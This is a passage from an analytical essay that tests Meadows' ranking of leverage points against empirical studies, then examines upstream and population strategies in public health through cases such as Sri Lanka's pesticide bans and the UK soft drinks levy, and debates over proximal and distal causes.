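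Delmas, Fischlein and Asensio combined 156 published field trials in *Information strategies and energy conservation behavior* (2013). The trials covered several kinds of information, including audits and comparisons with neighbours, and the average saving was 7.4%. But the more rigorous trials found savings of only around 2%. Less rigorous trials can overstate the effect because people who volunteer for an energy study may already want to save energy, and without a control group, savings from a mild winter can be mistaken for an effect of the information.

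Allcott's *Social norms and energy conservation* (2011) avoids both problems. The company Opower sent letters to randomly chosen American households comparing their electricity use with their neighbours', while other households got no letter. Across about 600,000 households, the letters reduced use by 2% on average. Allcott and Rogers (2014) found that when the letters stopped after two years, the saving persisted but shrank by 10 to 20% a year.

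The Dutch figure of 30% is a poor guide to what a similar change would achieve elsewhere. It is unclear whether the figure is wrong, but the two groups of homes may have differed in some other way, or people may have exaggerated the story as they retold it.

A 2% saving could still be good value, since a letter costs very little. Allcott estimated that electricity prices would have to rise by 11 to 20% to produce the same saving in the short run. This is a rare direct comparison between interventions ranked sixth and twelfth on Meadows' list, and it supports her order if leverage means effect per unit of effort, though a government willing to raise prices enough can get a much larger total reduction than 2%.

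### The toxic emissions inventory

Meadows' second example is the 1986 US disclosure law, which created a public database called the Toxics Release Inventory. She credited it with a 40% fall in emissions by 1990.

The fall is in reported emissions, which factories were allowed to estimate instead of measuring. In *Assessing the accuracy of self-reported data* (2006), de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from government air monitors. For some chemicals, companies reported large drops but the monitors did not show similar ones.

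Some of the decline may also come from the reporting rules. A factory has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a certain amount. If its use drops from just above the threshold to just below, its reported emissions go to zero while its actual emissions hardly change. Bennear's *What do we really know?* (2008) used records from Massachusetts to estimate that this effect could account for up to 40% of the reported decline there. Her data begin around the time Meadows' figure ends, so one can't subtract that share from Meadows' 40%.

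Even if emissions did fall, disclosure may not have been the cause. There were no comparable national figures from before the law, so nobody can check whether emissions were already falling. The law also applied to the whole country at once, which left no similar factories outside it to compare. Konar and Cohen partly addressed this problem in *Information as Regulation* (1997). They found that the companies whose share prices fell most when the emissions figures first came out later reduced their emissions more than others in their industry. This would fit with the bad publicity having worked, but these companies may also have had the most emissions that were cheap to eliminate.

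Disclosure therefore probably reduced emissions, but by an unknown amount that is likely less than 40%. The effect can't be expressed as an elasticity either, because the public had almost no information about these emissions before the law, so a percentage increase in information would be meaningless. This problem gets worse further up the list, because nobody knows what a 1% change in a paradigm would be.

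### Twelve places become four

Sustainability research mostly uses the four groups mentioned earlier instead of all twelve places. Abson, Fischer and colleagues (2016) introduced this grouping in *Leverage points for sustainability transformation*. They call the first groups "shallow" and the last ones "deep". They argue that many attempts to make society more sustainable target tangible but weak leverage points.

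Dorninger, Abson and colleagues set out to count them in a 2020 review with the same main title, *Leverage points for sustainability transformation*. They searched for empirical studies of food and energy systems that described or proposed a deliberate intervention. They kept 301 of 1,906 papers, 129 about food and 172 about energy, and assigned each intervention to one or more of the four groups.

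| Group | Places on Meadows' list | What it contains | Share in the review by Dorninger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 12 to 10 | Numbers such as taxes and standards, and physical stocks and flows | 41% |
| Feedbacks | 9 to 7 | Delays and feedback loops | 17% |
| Design | 6 to 4 | Information flows, rules and the power to change structure | 37% |
| Intent | 3 to 1 | Goals and the beliefs behind them | 5% |

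Intent is clearly rare in this research. Otherwise, the research is less one-sided than Abson and colleagues' complaint suggests, since design gets almost as much attention as parameters. But much of the design category consists of proposals to produce more knowledge, which counts as changing an information flow. Dorninger and colleagues suspect a natural bias among scientists, who tend to think the world needs more science.

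They also found that how researchers frame a problem is related to where they intervene. Engineers mostly worked on parameters, while researchers with a social or political approach paid more attention to design and intent. An engineer who never considers the rules may therefore miss something a sociologist would quickly notice, and vice versa.

The reported outcomes fit the ranking poorly. Studies that proposed or observed lower emissions, more efficient technology or new business mostly intervened on parameters. Studies whose outcome was a change in norms or paradigms mostly intervened on intent, but this is nearly circular, because intervening on intent already means trying to change beliefs. These results don't show whether parameters or deeper interventions work better, because the review didn't measure how large the outcomes were, and lower emissions are easier to record than a new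 way of thinking.

Policy documents seem to lean further towards numbers. Taheem, Woods-Townsend and colleagues (2022), in *How do local authority plans to tackle obesity reflect systems thinking?*, looked for obesity plans from Southampton and 19 similar local authorities in England and obtained plans from ten of them. They classified the actions using Meadows' original places, but left out the power to transcend paradigms because a council was unlikely to attempt it. Most actions fell under numbers. Few plans addressed delays or either kind of feedback loop, although two plans included actions at ten of the eleven remaining places.

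A council can easily write a statement that fits a place on the list, though, without changing what anybody believes. Taheem and colleagues classed one council's statement that it would be "an active, healthy city" under paradigms, and an aim to offer support to people who want to lose weight under goals. They did record whether each plan criticised the existing paradigm or only described a better one, and most plans only described a better one.

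Both reviews support Meadows' weaker claim, that people spend more time on parameters than on goals and beliefs, but not her estimate that 99% of people's attention goes to numbers. The reviews count different things, and neither measures attention in general, which is what she was estimating. Whether people are wrong to focus on parameters depends on whether her ranking is right.

### Is the ranking true by definition?

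Some versions of the ranking include the effect of a change in the definition of depth. *Reconnecting with nature for sustainability* defines shallow leverage points as places where changes are relatively ineffective, and deep ones as places where even minor changes can alter the whole system's behaviour. *Unlocking and accelerating transformations to the SDGs*, a review of research on the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, also includes difficulty, defining shallow places as easy to change but with little effect, and deep places as hard to change but potentially transformative.

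With these definitions, nobody could discover that a shallow intervention had a large effect, because the large effect would make it deep. Combining effect with difficulty also leaves no room for interventions that are easy and effective or hard and ineffective, which are the cases that matter most to someone with a limited budget. A campaigner could spend a career on a hard, ineffective intervention, believing that the resistance proves it is deep.

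Meadows' own list fares better because she defined most of her places by what kind of thing they are. A tax rate is a number whether or not it achieves anything, so it could in principle matter more than a rule. But she made an exception for numbers that set off something higher on the list, so if a tax works unusually well, a defender of the ranking can say that it changed the gain of a reinforcing loop. The defender can also dismiss a failed campaign to change a paradigm by saying that it never really changed the paradigm. Each reply may be correct in a given case, but someone who is free to use both after seeing the results can protect the ranking from any evidence.

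A fair test would therefore have to classify interventions before their results were known, then compare their effects over the same period and for similar amounts of effort. Researchers would have to agree on how to classify them, and the food-systems study mentioned above reports that there is no standard, widely accepted method for identifying leverage points qualitatively. Existing classifications differ. In Dorninger and colleagues' review, engineering research mostly works on parameters, while Linnér and Wibeck (2021), in *Drivers of sustainability transformations*, say that technological innovation mostly affects delays and balancing loops, which belong to feedbacks. The two papers classified different material, but somebody comparing "technology" with "governance" would get different results from the two schemes.

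Some interventions also fit more than one group. *Leverage points to foster human–nature connectedness in cultural landscapes* names small-scale farming as a leverage point. Small farms involve physical elements such as land use and crop rotation, but the rules and goals of the wider system constrain people's ability to run them. The authors conclude that such leverage points cut across the groups.

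The best argument for the ranking is that some leverage points constrain others. Dorninger and colleagues say that a system's intent shapes its design, and its design determines what feedback people get, which limits which parameters they can adjust and how far. They add that work on parameters is valuable and even indispensable. Even if this argument about constraint is right, changing the intent may not be the better choice in a particular case. For example, a council that already has permission to build ten cycle lanes but has built only two is not limited by its goals.

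A change lower on Meadows' list can also loosen the constraint. A city might close one street to cars for practical reasons, and residents who opposed the closure might come to like it and start asking what streets are for. A change to the physical layout would then have altered a belief. Her list can describe this sequence, but her ranking gives no reason to start with the physical layout.

Defenders of the list can reply that critics expect too much of it. Meadows called it an invitation to think more broadly, and Fischer and Riechers recommend a leverage points perspective as a heuristic that helps people search. Linnér and Wibeck read Meadows similarly. They are wary of the word "lever" because it suggests a simple machine where one push gives the desired result, but they think "leverage points" can encourage people to consider how different parts of a system might respond.

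This is a good reply, and it changes what the evidence has to show. A search guide can have some ranks wrong, as long as it helps people find useful interventions they would otherwise have missed, often enough to be worth the time. One could test that by giving similar teams the same problem, some with the list and some without, and comparing how well their proposals worked. *Structuring and advancing solution-oriented research for sustainability* makes the related suggestion that researchers could learn more about leverage points from experiments and from evaluating solutions after they have been put into practice.

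But only people who use the list for searching can give that reply. Taheem and colleagues conclude that public health decision-makers should prioritize higher leverage points, especially when money is short. Their study didn't measure anyone's weight, so this advice comes from the ranking, not from what they found in the plans. A council could reasonably use their results to notice that its plan does nothing about delays or feedback, but it would need other evidence before cancelling a weight-management service to pay for a campaign to change how the city thinks about food.

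## Upstream prevention in public health

A council choosing between a weight-management service and a campaign to change how residents think about food faces a question that people in public health have argued over for fifty years, often using the metaphor of a river.

### The doctor on the riverbank

McKinlay got the story from his friend Irving Zola, a sociologist, and traced it to a talk Zola gave in 1970. A doctor is standing beside a fast river when he hears a drowning man cry out. He jumps in, pulls the man to shore and gives him artificial respiration. Just as the man begins to breathe, somebody else cries for help, so the doctor jumps back in, and this goes on without end. He says he is so busy with the rescues that he has no time to see "who the hell is upstream pushing them all in".

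In the story, somebody pushes the people into the river, and McKinlay took that part seriously. The organisers of a conference on how behavioural science could reduce heart disease had asked him to review its social causes, and he spent much of the paper on companies. He called them "manufacturers of illness", meaning people, interest groups and organisations that produce goods and services and, as an inevitable by-product, widespread disease and death. In his view, they also helped to build the health services that deal with the results.

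He did not want the doctor to stop, and he accepted that downstream work does considerable short-term good and that somebody has to meet people's immediate needs. His claim of its "ultimate futility" is harder to accept. The doctor's rescues change how many people die, so they are futile at most as a way of reducing the number who enter the river and cry for help.

McKinlay's main example was food, then a $161 billion industry in the United States. Baking companies took fourteen nutrients out of flour to whiten it, put back synthetic versions of some, and called the flour "enriched". Preservatives let manufacturers buy ingredients when they were cheap and hold back the finished product until prices rose. The average American adult ate 126 pounds (57 kg) of sugar a year, and some children's cereals were half sugar. Americans saw about $2 billion worth of food advertising a year, and Coca-Cola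 alone spent $71 million in 1971.

These figures show that companies were trying hard to sell unhealthy food, but not how much of the change in people's diets came from the advertising rather than from low prices, convenience or a liking for sugar. McKinlay also blamed sugar for cancer as well as diabetes and heart disease, without citing a study for it.

He thought health workers were losing to these companies for two reasons. Health workers arrive late, when people already have the habit. Advertisers also use behavioural science better than health educators do, because they link a product to something people already want, such as cigarettes to masculinity or sweets to being a good parent. He complained that health advertisements were mostly boring.

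Health workers then blame people for the result, which McKinlay compared to blaming them for being unable to swim after someone has pushed them in. At the time, doctors linked heart disease to an impatient, competitive "Type A" personality and tried to teach such people to relax. McKinlay accepted the link, which later research has largely failed to confirm, but pointed out that employers were looking for such people. He found job advertisements in one Sunday's New York Times for "aggressive self-starters" and "those who like to compete".

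He made proposals in three areas and expected most from legislation. He suggested a tax that would tie a company's spending on health to its spending on advertising. A cigarette company that spent $1 million on advertising would have to give $3 million to health work. For products that were useless but fairly harmless, such as nasal sprays, the ratio might be one to one. An independent agency would distribute the money, because he didn't trust gifts from industry. The American Medical Association, for example, had sided with tobacco companies in 1965 and accepted about $18 million from them for research. In Meadows' terms, the ratio is a number, but the tax would also create a balancing loop, since a company that advertised more would automatically pay for more work to counter the effects.

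McKinlay wanted schools to teach children about the companies as well as about their own behaviour. He noted that at an average Thanksgiving dinner the turkey might come from the Greyhound bus company, the lettuce from Dow Chemical and the potatoes from Boeing. He hoped that people who knew such things would put pressure on the companies and weaken their lobbying, but admitted that he was "at a loss" about how to regulate lobbying directly.

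### Levels of prevention

Doctors already had another way of classifying prevention, by how far the disease has progressed. Primary prevention, such as a measles vaccine, stops a disease before it starts. Secondary prevention, such as bowel cancer screening, finds a disease early, usually before symptoms appear, so that treatment is more likely to work. Tertiary prevention, such as exercise classes after a heart attack, limits the damage from an existing disease. Some writers add a "quaternary" level, but *The concept of prevention* lists three definitions of it that are hard to reconcile. One of them is rehabilitation, which most people would call tertiary.

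These levels describe the patient's condition, whereas "upstream" and "downstream" describe how far back in the chain of causes a measure acts. A doctor who persuades a healthy man to give up smoking is doing primary prevention, but McKinlay would still call it downstream because it changes the smoker and leaves the tobacco company alone. He described a chain in which the activities of companies lead to risky behaviour, which leads to illness and death. Medicine deals with the illness and most prevention deals with the behaviour, so he regarded most prevention as downstream too. More than twenty years later, McKinlay (1998) repeated this criticism of one-to-one advice in *Paradigmatic obstacles to improving the health of populations*. Upstream measures can also support tertiary prevention, as when a legislature requires every employer to give workers paid leave for cardiac rehabilitation.

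### Many people at small risk

In 1985, Geoffrey Rose, a British epidemiologist who studied heart disease, gave a different reason for acting on whole populations. His argument was mostly arithmetic and did not depend on anyone upstream being to blame.

Rose began by asking, as doctors do, why this patient got this disease now. Researchers try to answer that question by comparing sick people with healthy ones. But if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, they would find only differences in susceptibility and conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. A similar problem arises with blood pressure, which varied about as much among Kenyan nomads as among London civil servants, perhaps for the same mainly genetic reasons. Yet high blood pressure was common in London and absent among the nomads because the whole range of readings was higher in London, and researchers could not find out why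 by comparing Londoners with each other.

Rose distinguished two strategies. The high-risk strategy is to find the people most likely to fall ill and treat or advise them. The population strategy is to lower risk a little for everyone.

He used Down's syndrome to show how many cases the high-risk strategy can miss. The chance of having a baby with the condition rises steeply with the mother's age, but most mothers are young. His figures give the following results for 100,000 births.

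| Mother's age | Births | Risk per 1,000 births | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 78,000 | 0.7 | 54.6 |
| 30–34 | 16,000 | 1.3 | 20.8 |
| 35–39 | 5,000 | 3.7 | 18.5 |
| 40–44 | 950 | 13.1 | 12.4 |
| 45 and over | 50 | 34.6 | 1.7 |

A mother of 45 has about fifty times the risk of a mother under 30. But mothers under 30 have half of the 108 cases, and mothers of 40 and over have only 13%. A measure that prevented every case among mothers of 40 and over would prevent 14 cases, while a much weaker measure that cut everybody's risk by a quarter would prevent 27.

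However, nearly everyone who took part in the weaker measure would gain little from it. It would lower the risk for a woman under 30 from 0.7 to about 0.5 per 1,000, so roughly 5,700 such women would have to take part to prevent one case. Rose used the term "prevention paradox" for the way a measure can do a great deal for a population while offering very little to each person in it. People have little reason to take part in such a measure. Doctors also lose heart, because nobody thanks them for preventing an illness.

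Even a rare harm can cancel a small benefit. Suppose that the measure seriously harmed one woman in 5,000. Among the 78,000 women under 30, it would harm about 16 and prevent about 14 cases. Among women aged 40 to 44, it would prevent about 16 cases for each woman it harmed, so it could be right for only the older group. Rose cited a World Health Organization trial of the cholesterol-lowering drug clofibrate. The drug seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about one person in 1,000 a year. He was therefore more willing to remove a harmful exposure, such as smoke, than to give everyone a new drug.

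Another problem with the high-risk strategy is that doctors are bad at predicting who will have a heart attack. In a British study that Rose cited, men with both known risk factors and early signs of heart disease made up 2% of the participants and had 12% of the heart attacks over five years, but 78% of these men had none. By contrast, he calculated that lowering everyone's blood pressure by 10 mmHg would prevent about 30% of the deaths attributable to blood pressure.

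That calculation assumes a 10 mmHg drop in blood pressure across a whole country, which would be very hard to achieve. Other researchers have assumed much smaller changes. Jackson, Lynch and Harper (2006), in *Preventing coronary heart disease*, discuss a Canadian model in which a population strategy lowers cholesterol by 2% and coronary deaths by 2.7%.

Whether Rose's arithmetic applies also depends on the disease. It seems to apply to dementia. *How many future dementia cases would be missed* cites a test of four risk scores in which 84% to 91% of later cases occurred in people classed as at normal risk. But the high-risk strategy can be more efficient when many cases arise in a high-risk group, as *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* points out. Silicosis, a lung disease, occurs almost entirely in people who breathe rock dust at work, so there would be no point in giving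 masks to the whole country.

Later writers sometimes treat the population strategy as upstream and care for high-risk patients as downstream, for example in *Prevention and Control Strategies for Non-Communicable Disease*. Population-wide prevention and upstream prevention overlap but are not the same. A television campaign to get everybody to eat less salt is aimed at the whole population, but it relies on individuals to change and requires nothing of the makers of salty food.

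### When treatment does more

Rose's Down's syndrome example is awkward because nobody knows how to lower every woman's risk. Cuckle (2005) wrote in *Primary prevention of Down's syndrome* that decades of research had not found the main cause. Screening during pregnancy could detect more than 90% of cases. Doctors call this secondary prevention, but many people would object to the term because screening works by giving women the option of an abortion and doesn't prevent anyone from having the condition.

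Insulin is a clearer case of a downstream measure doing more than an upstream one. Until doctors first treated a patient with it in 1922, a child with type 1 diabetes usually died within a few years of diagnosis. Insulin does not treat the cause, and patients need it for the rest of their lives, which is the kind of endless rescue that the doctor at the river complains about. Yet it turned a fatal disease into one that people live with for decades, while researchers still have no established way to prevent it permanently.

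Rose thought the high-risk strategy would be necessary as long as the underlying causes of a disease remained unknown or beyond anyone's control.

### Why the gap between rich and poor comes back

In 1964 the American sociologist Charles Kadushin argued that poorer Americans were no more likely to develop disease than richer ones. He reasoned that poor people had been sicker because of problems such as bad sanitation and a lack of vaccines, and that since these differences were disappearing, the gap in health should too.

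*Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Disease* (Link and Phelan, 1995) set out to explain why poorer people still had worse health after older health risks declined. Other risks had replaced the old ones. For example, before the 1960s, there was no evidence that poorer Americans smoked more than richer ones. The difference appeared once people learned that smoking was dangerous, because those with more money and education were more likely to quit.

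Link and Phelan call social position a "fundamental cause" of disease. It gives people resources such as money, knowledge, power, prestige and helpful friends, which they can use against whatever threatens their health. In the examples Phelan and Link (2015) give, people with more resources can avoid the places where cholera spreads, and they can eat better and see better doctors when the threat is heart disease. Social position therefore affects many diseases by many routes, and blocking one route leaves the others open.

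The argument depends on diseases, risks and treatments continuing to change. Suppose that disease A kills 10 in every 1,000 poor people each year and 5 in every 1,000 rich people, while disease B kills 6 in every 1,000 of both. A vaccine then eliminates disease A, and the gap disappears. Later, a new test for disease B reaches rich people first, and their death rate falls to 3 per 1,000. Poor people are now twice as likely as rich people to die of these diseases, up from about one and a half times at the start.

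Deaths in the example have nevertheless fallen by more than 60% among the poor and more than 70% among the rich. Link and Phelan accept that dealing with particular risk factors improves public health, but they claim it won't eliminate the difference between rich and poor. Someone who cares mainly about the total number of deaths could agree with them and still prefer the vaccine.

One objection is that illness may cause poverty rather than the other way round. Link and Phelan respond by pointing to misfortunes that a person's illness could not have caused. For example, car workers who lost their jobs when a plant closed had worse mental health than workers whose plant stayed open. The objection is right in some cases, though. For schizophrenia, the results of a large study in Israel fitted better with the illness lowering people's social position than with low social position causing the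 illness.

These studies support the general idea that social conditions affect health, but not the more specific claim about resources. A better test is to look at diseases that nobody can do much about, where money and knowledge should help little. In *Fundamental Causes of Social Inequalities in Mortality* (2004), Phelan, Link and other researchers found that social position was more strongly related to deaths from highly preventable causes than to deaths from less preventable ones, as the theory predicts.

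Link and Phelan advise policymakers to ask what puts people "at risk of risks". For instance, Americans get a lot of advice about cooking meat thoroughly and washing the chopping board. They only need it because contaminated meat reaches the shops, and in the 1980s the government cut the number of inspectors and deregulated meat processing. Link and Phelan also suggest that a modest effect on many diseases may be worth more than a strong effect on one. They want proof that a measure works outside an experiment, because researchers who provide a healthy diet in a trial have removed whatever was stopping people from eating one.

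### Pesticides, soft drinks and smoke

In the mid-1990s Sri Lanka had one of the highest suicide rates in the world, 47 per 100,000 people a year, and pesticides accounted for about 80% of the deaths. Many small farmers kept pesticides at home, and most people in Asia who poison themselves act on impulse. If the pesticide within reach is less toxic, more of them survive. Sri Lanka had been banning the most toxic pesticides since the 1980s, and between 2008 and 2011 it phased out three more, which, hospital researchers had found, caused three quarters of fatal pesticide poisonings.

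*Suicide prevention through means restriction* (Knipe, Chang and colleagues, 2017) used police records to compare suicides after these bans with the number expected if the trend from 2001 to 2010 had continued. In 2015 there were 937 fewer pesticide suicides than expected. Suicides by other methods were above the expected number, by 23% according to the paper's table and 43% according to its text, so some people probably switched methods. There were still 495 fewer suicides overall than expected (95% confidence interval 191 to 828).

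The researchers had no similar country without bans to compare with, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. Unemployment was falling, for example, and health care may have improved. Knipe and colleagues argue that such gradual changes would not explain why the drop was so abrupt.

Hospital records support their explanation. *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka* (Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues, 2024) covers 79,780 patients who came to ten hospitals between 2002 and 2019 after poisoning themselves with any substance. Among those who had taken a pesticide, the share who died fell from 10.9% before the bans to 3.9% afterwards. After allowing for earlier trends, the researchers estimated that the bans coincided with a 67% drop in this share.

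The government later banned four much less toxic pesticides for reasons unrelated to self-poisoning, with effect from 2015. Noghrehchi and colleagues found no fall in pesticide poisonings afterwards, and the share of patients who died rose, possibly because some people took something more toxic instead. Both rounds of bans were equally far upstream, but their results differed because the government chose different products. It could choose well the first time because doctors downstream had recorded which pesticides were killing their patients.

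A measure aimed at households, lockable pesticide storage, did worse. *Effectiveness of household lockable pesticide storage to reduce pesticide self-poisoning* (Pearson, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial in which some villages received lockable containers, partly buried outside the house, and others did not. The trial included 53,471 households, according to *Cost-effectiveness analyses of self-harm strategies*. The containers had no effect on the risk of suicidal behaviour, according to *Are left-behind families of migrant workers at increased risk of attempted suicide?*.

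*Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka* estimates that the country's suicide rate has fallen by 70% since 1995, mainly because of pesticide regulation, saving about 93,000 lives. Sri Lanka achieved this without fully addressing the psychological, social and cultural reasons why people become suicidal. A government can therefore save many lives by acting in the middle of a causal chain, without first finding the root cause.

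The UK's soft drinks levy also acts on a product, but through its price. The government announced it in March 2016 and started charging it in April 2018. Manufacturers paid 18p a litre on drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar per 100 ml and 24p on those with at least 8 grams, so a company could avoid the tax by reducing the sugar in its drinks, and many did. *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (Scarborough et al., 2020) found that the share of drinks above the 5-gram threshold fell from 49% to 15% between 2015 and 2019.

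The effect on obesity is less certain. *Associations between trajectories of obesity prevalence in English primary school children* uses measurements of more than a million schoolchildren a year to compare obesity in November 2019 with the trend before the levy's announcement. Among girls aged 10 and 11, obesity was 1.6 percentage points lower than expected from that trend. There was no such fall among boys of the same age. It is hard to see why a tax on sugar would help only girls, so the levy may not explain all of the difference.

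Estimates for smoke-free laws vary even more. Scotland banned smoking in enclosed public places in 2006. Pell and colleagues (2008), in *Smoke-free Legislation and Hospitalizations for Acute Coronary Syndrome*, found that nine Scottish hospitals then admitted 17% fewer patients with heart attacks and similar emergencies, while admissions in England, which had no ban yet, fell by 4%. When England introduced its own ban in 2007, Sims and colleagues (2010), in *Short term impact of smoke-free legislation in England*, estimated that it reduced emergency admissions for heart attacks by only 2.4%. They thought this figure was probably smaller because of their study's design and because people in England were already breathing in less secondhand smoke. But 2.4% still meant about 1,200 fewer admissions in the first year, which illustrates Rose's point that a small reduction in risk across a whole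 population can prevent many cases.

### Who benefits from advice

Advice may help most the people who need it least. McKinlay thought this was because people deal with their most urgent needs first. He considered it rational for a family about to lose its home to give a leaflet about exercise a low priority. Link and Phelan's theory predicts the same pattern, because advice provides only knowledge and people need other resources to act on it. *Framing action to reduce health inequalities* (McMahon, 2021) reviews how writers use the river metaphor and describes some who argue for regulating industry, partly because people with high incomes take up downstream measures more and gain more from them.

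Systematic reviews give some support to the idea that upstream measures are less likely to widen health inequalities than measures aimed at individuals. McGill and colleagues (2015), in *Are interventions to promote healthy eating equally effective for all?*, reviewed 36 studies. Price changes tended to work best for people of lower social position. Measures aimed at individuals tended to work better for those of higher position, and all four dietary counselling programmes looked likely to widen inequalities. Lorenc and colleagues (2013), in *What types of interventions generate inequalities?*, combined the results of 12 earlier reviews. They found some evidence that media campaigns widen inequalities and that higher tobacco prices narrow them. However, workplace smoking bans also seemed to widen inequalities, so measures that change everyone's surroundings can still have unequal effects.

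For many kinds of measure, Lorenc and colleagues found no data on inequalities. There is also more research on advice than on laws, because researchers can fairly easily assign some patients to counselling and others to nothing, but a government can't do that with a national tax. Some of the writers in McMahon's review speak of an "inverse evidence law", by which the measures that researchers think most effective have the least evidence behind them. This may be true, but people who already favour a policy have a motive to believe it. A programme that widens inequalities may still improve the health of the poor, but by less than it improves the health of the rich. Before dropping such a programme, a council would have to decide whether it cares more about narrowing inequalities or improving the health of the poor.

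### The product and the producer

Sri Lanka's bans removed certain products from the market, but McKinlay was worried about the power of the companies that make such products. A company that can no longer sell one pesticide can sell another, with the same sales staff and lobbyists. Sri Lanka had to keep banning products as each became common in self-poisoning. The soft drinks levy goes a little further, because it gives manufacturers a reason to change their recipes, but it leaves their advertising and their influence over government much as they were. Researchers now study the commercial determinants of health, which are the ways companies' products, marketing and lobbying affect health.

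Meadows' list similarly separates rules, such as bans, from power over the rules, which was McKinlay's concern. Sri Lanka's experience suggests that a government doesn't always have to reduce manufacturers' power over the rules first. If it can already ban the right products, it can save many lives even while the manufacturers keep their wealth and connections.

In other cases, the producers' power determines whether a ban is passed and on what terms. McKinlay gave the example of a 1965 American law on cigarette labelling and advertising. The law limited federal agencies' power to regulate cigarette advertising and cancelled state and city efforts to do so, although it looked like a public health measure.

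## What makes a cause upstream

People in public health would describe a pesticide ban, a soft drinks levy and a higher minimum wage as upstream measures, but not always for the same reason. They may mean that a measure deals with a cause that comes earlier in time, or with one further back on a causal path, which affects the outcome through another cause. They may also mean that the cause operates at a larger social scale, as a national law does compared with one person's diet. Some use the word for whichever cause has the strongest effect. Others use it for the cause that deserves the blame, as when McKinlay asked who was pushing people into the river.

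Different causes can count as upstream in the same case, depending on which of these five meanings is used. For example, a man might inherit a gene variant that makes nicotine harder to give up, start smoking at 16 after a cigarette company advertises heavily in his town, and develop lung cancer at 62.

| Meaning of "upstream" | Gene variant | Advertising | Smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in time | Present from conception | Shortly before he turns 16 | From 16 onwards |
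| Further back on the path | One step behind smoking | One step behind smoking | Closest to the cancer |
| Larger social scale | A molecule | A company and a town | One person |
| Stronger effect on his risk | Modest | Modest | Very large |
| More to blame | Nobody | The company | Open to dispute |

The gene variant is the most upstream of the three in time. The advertising is the most upstream in scale and probably in blame. Smoking has by far the strongest effect, although it is the closest to the cancer. On the causal path, the gene variant and the advertising are equally upstream, because both affect whether he smokes and neither affects the other.

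Even a single cause can be hard to assign to one scale. Tobacco smoke is a risk to individuals, and it does its damage to cells and molecules. *Educational note* points out that political and economic factors, such as how freely the tobacco industry can sell in poor countries, also affect how much smoke people breathe. Researchers can therefore study the same cause at three scales.

According to *On the Interpretation and Use of Mediation*, people in law and in linguistics treat a remote cause as less of a cause, or as no cause at all. McKinlay instead held the remote company responsible. A lawyer and a sociologist could therefore agree on every step between the advertisement and the tumour but disagree about who is to blame.

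### Krieger's case against "proximal" and "distal"

The epidemiologist Nancy Krieger argued in *Proximal, Distal, and the Politics of Causation* (2008) that public health should stop using the words "proximal" and "distal" because they mix up measures of space, time, level and causal strength. "Level" here means scale, from the inside of the body up to whole societies.

Krieger's history of the words "proximal" and "distal" explains how this happened. The philosopher Lauren Ross and the psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler summarise it in their reply to her, *Proximal and Distal Causes in Medicine* (2023). Anatomists used the words for distance in space, calling the elbow proximal and the wrist distal because the elbow is nearer the centre of the body. Geologists and others extended them to distance in time. Krieger thinks inverse-square laws in physics then encouraged people to expect close causes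 to be powerful ones. Under the law of gravity, for example, an object twice as far away pulls a quarter as hard.

Causes of disease don't follow such a law. Ross and Kendler point out that decisions in Washington can determine whether people on the other side of the country have access to health care. They also note that when a gene explains a disease, nobody considers the damaged protein a more potent cause just because it is one step closer to the illness.

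Krieger's main example is the cigarette. In the passage that Frakt quotes, she describes it both as burning leaves whose smoke carries nicotine and carcinogens deep into the lungs and as a very profitable product that involves marketing, taxes, farm workers, land ownership and international treaties. Krieger concludes that levels coexist and all have their influence at once, and that dividing causes into proximal and distal hides the connections between them.

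She proposed that people talk explicitly about levels, pathways and power instead. Someone who now calls a tobacco tax "upstream" would have to say that a national government raises the price, that fewer teenagers start smoking as a result, and that the companies that lose sales will lobby against it. This description is much longer, but it gives a reader more claims to check.

Her point about simultaneity doesn't fully support her conclusion, though. Things at different levels can exist at the same time, and a change in one can still lead to a change in another. If a government raises tobacco tax in April and sales fall in May because of it, the tax increase is earlier on the causal path than the fall in sales, even though taxes and cigarettes have existed together for centuries.

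### Three places for a social cause

Ross and Kendler accept many of Krieger's criticisms but want to keep the words and use them precisely. They use an account of causation in which one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. This gives a way to test whether one cause acts through another. Suppose that poverty causes cholera only by exposing people to dirty water. Reducing poverty would then reduce cholera, but not in a city where everyone already has clean water. Poverty is upstream of dirty water in this example because it affects cholera through the water.

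In the usual model of proximal and distal causes, social causes are upstream and biological causes are downstream. Ross and Kendler argue that this is right for some diseases, and that social causes can also occupy two other positions.

Infectious diseases such as cholera and Covid-19 fit the usual model. Clean water and safe jobs affect who is exposed to the germ, and the germ then causes the disease. These social causes are distal, and they explain why the disease is more common among poor people, which biology alone does not. But even here, some biological causes are not on the path from social conditions to disease. A person's genes, which poverty didn't cause, may affect how ill the germ makes them.

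In other cases social and biological causes are parallel: neither acts through the other, so neither is upstream. Ross and Kendler discuss a model in which genes and processed meat both affect the risk of stomach cancer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the riskiest genes add 3 cases per 1,000 people and a diet high in processed meat adds 2. Changing the diet then prevents 2 cases per 1,000 whatever people's genes are. (In other models, the effect of the diet depends on the genes.) Some researchers call genes distal because people have them from the start, but Ross and Kendler warn that an earlier cause is not necessarily further back on the causal path.

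A social cause can also be the proximal one. In some studies, gene variants that parents carry but did not pass on to their child still seem to affect how far the child gets in education, presumably because they affect what the parents do, such as how much they discuss at dinner or whether they visit museums. The home is then the proximal cause, and the parents' genes are upstream of it. A good school might make up for a dull home without changing anyone's genes, so the best place to intervene would be social and downstream.

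The position of a cause doesn't show how useful it is to act on it. Ross and Kendler quote epidemiologists who wrote in 1998 that interventions become less efficient and less effective as they move upstream, but reply that restrictions on marketing and selling alcohol do more to reduce alcoholism than treating individuals does. Similarly, a few policies can persuade people to stop smoking, whereas acting further downstream would mean dealing with many carcinogens and many kinds of damaged cell.

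Once Ross and Kendler have limited the words to positions on a causal path, the remaining dispute is mostly about whether other people will do the same. Ross and Kendler think clarifying what the words mean is more realistic than banning them, and they point out that "level", one of Krieger's replacements, is vaguer than the words she wants to remove. But people in public health have used "upstream" loosely for fifty years, and a precise definition in a philosophy paper may not change that.

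### A condition, an exposure and a treatment

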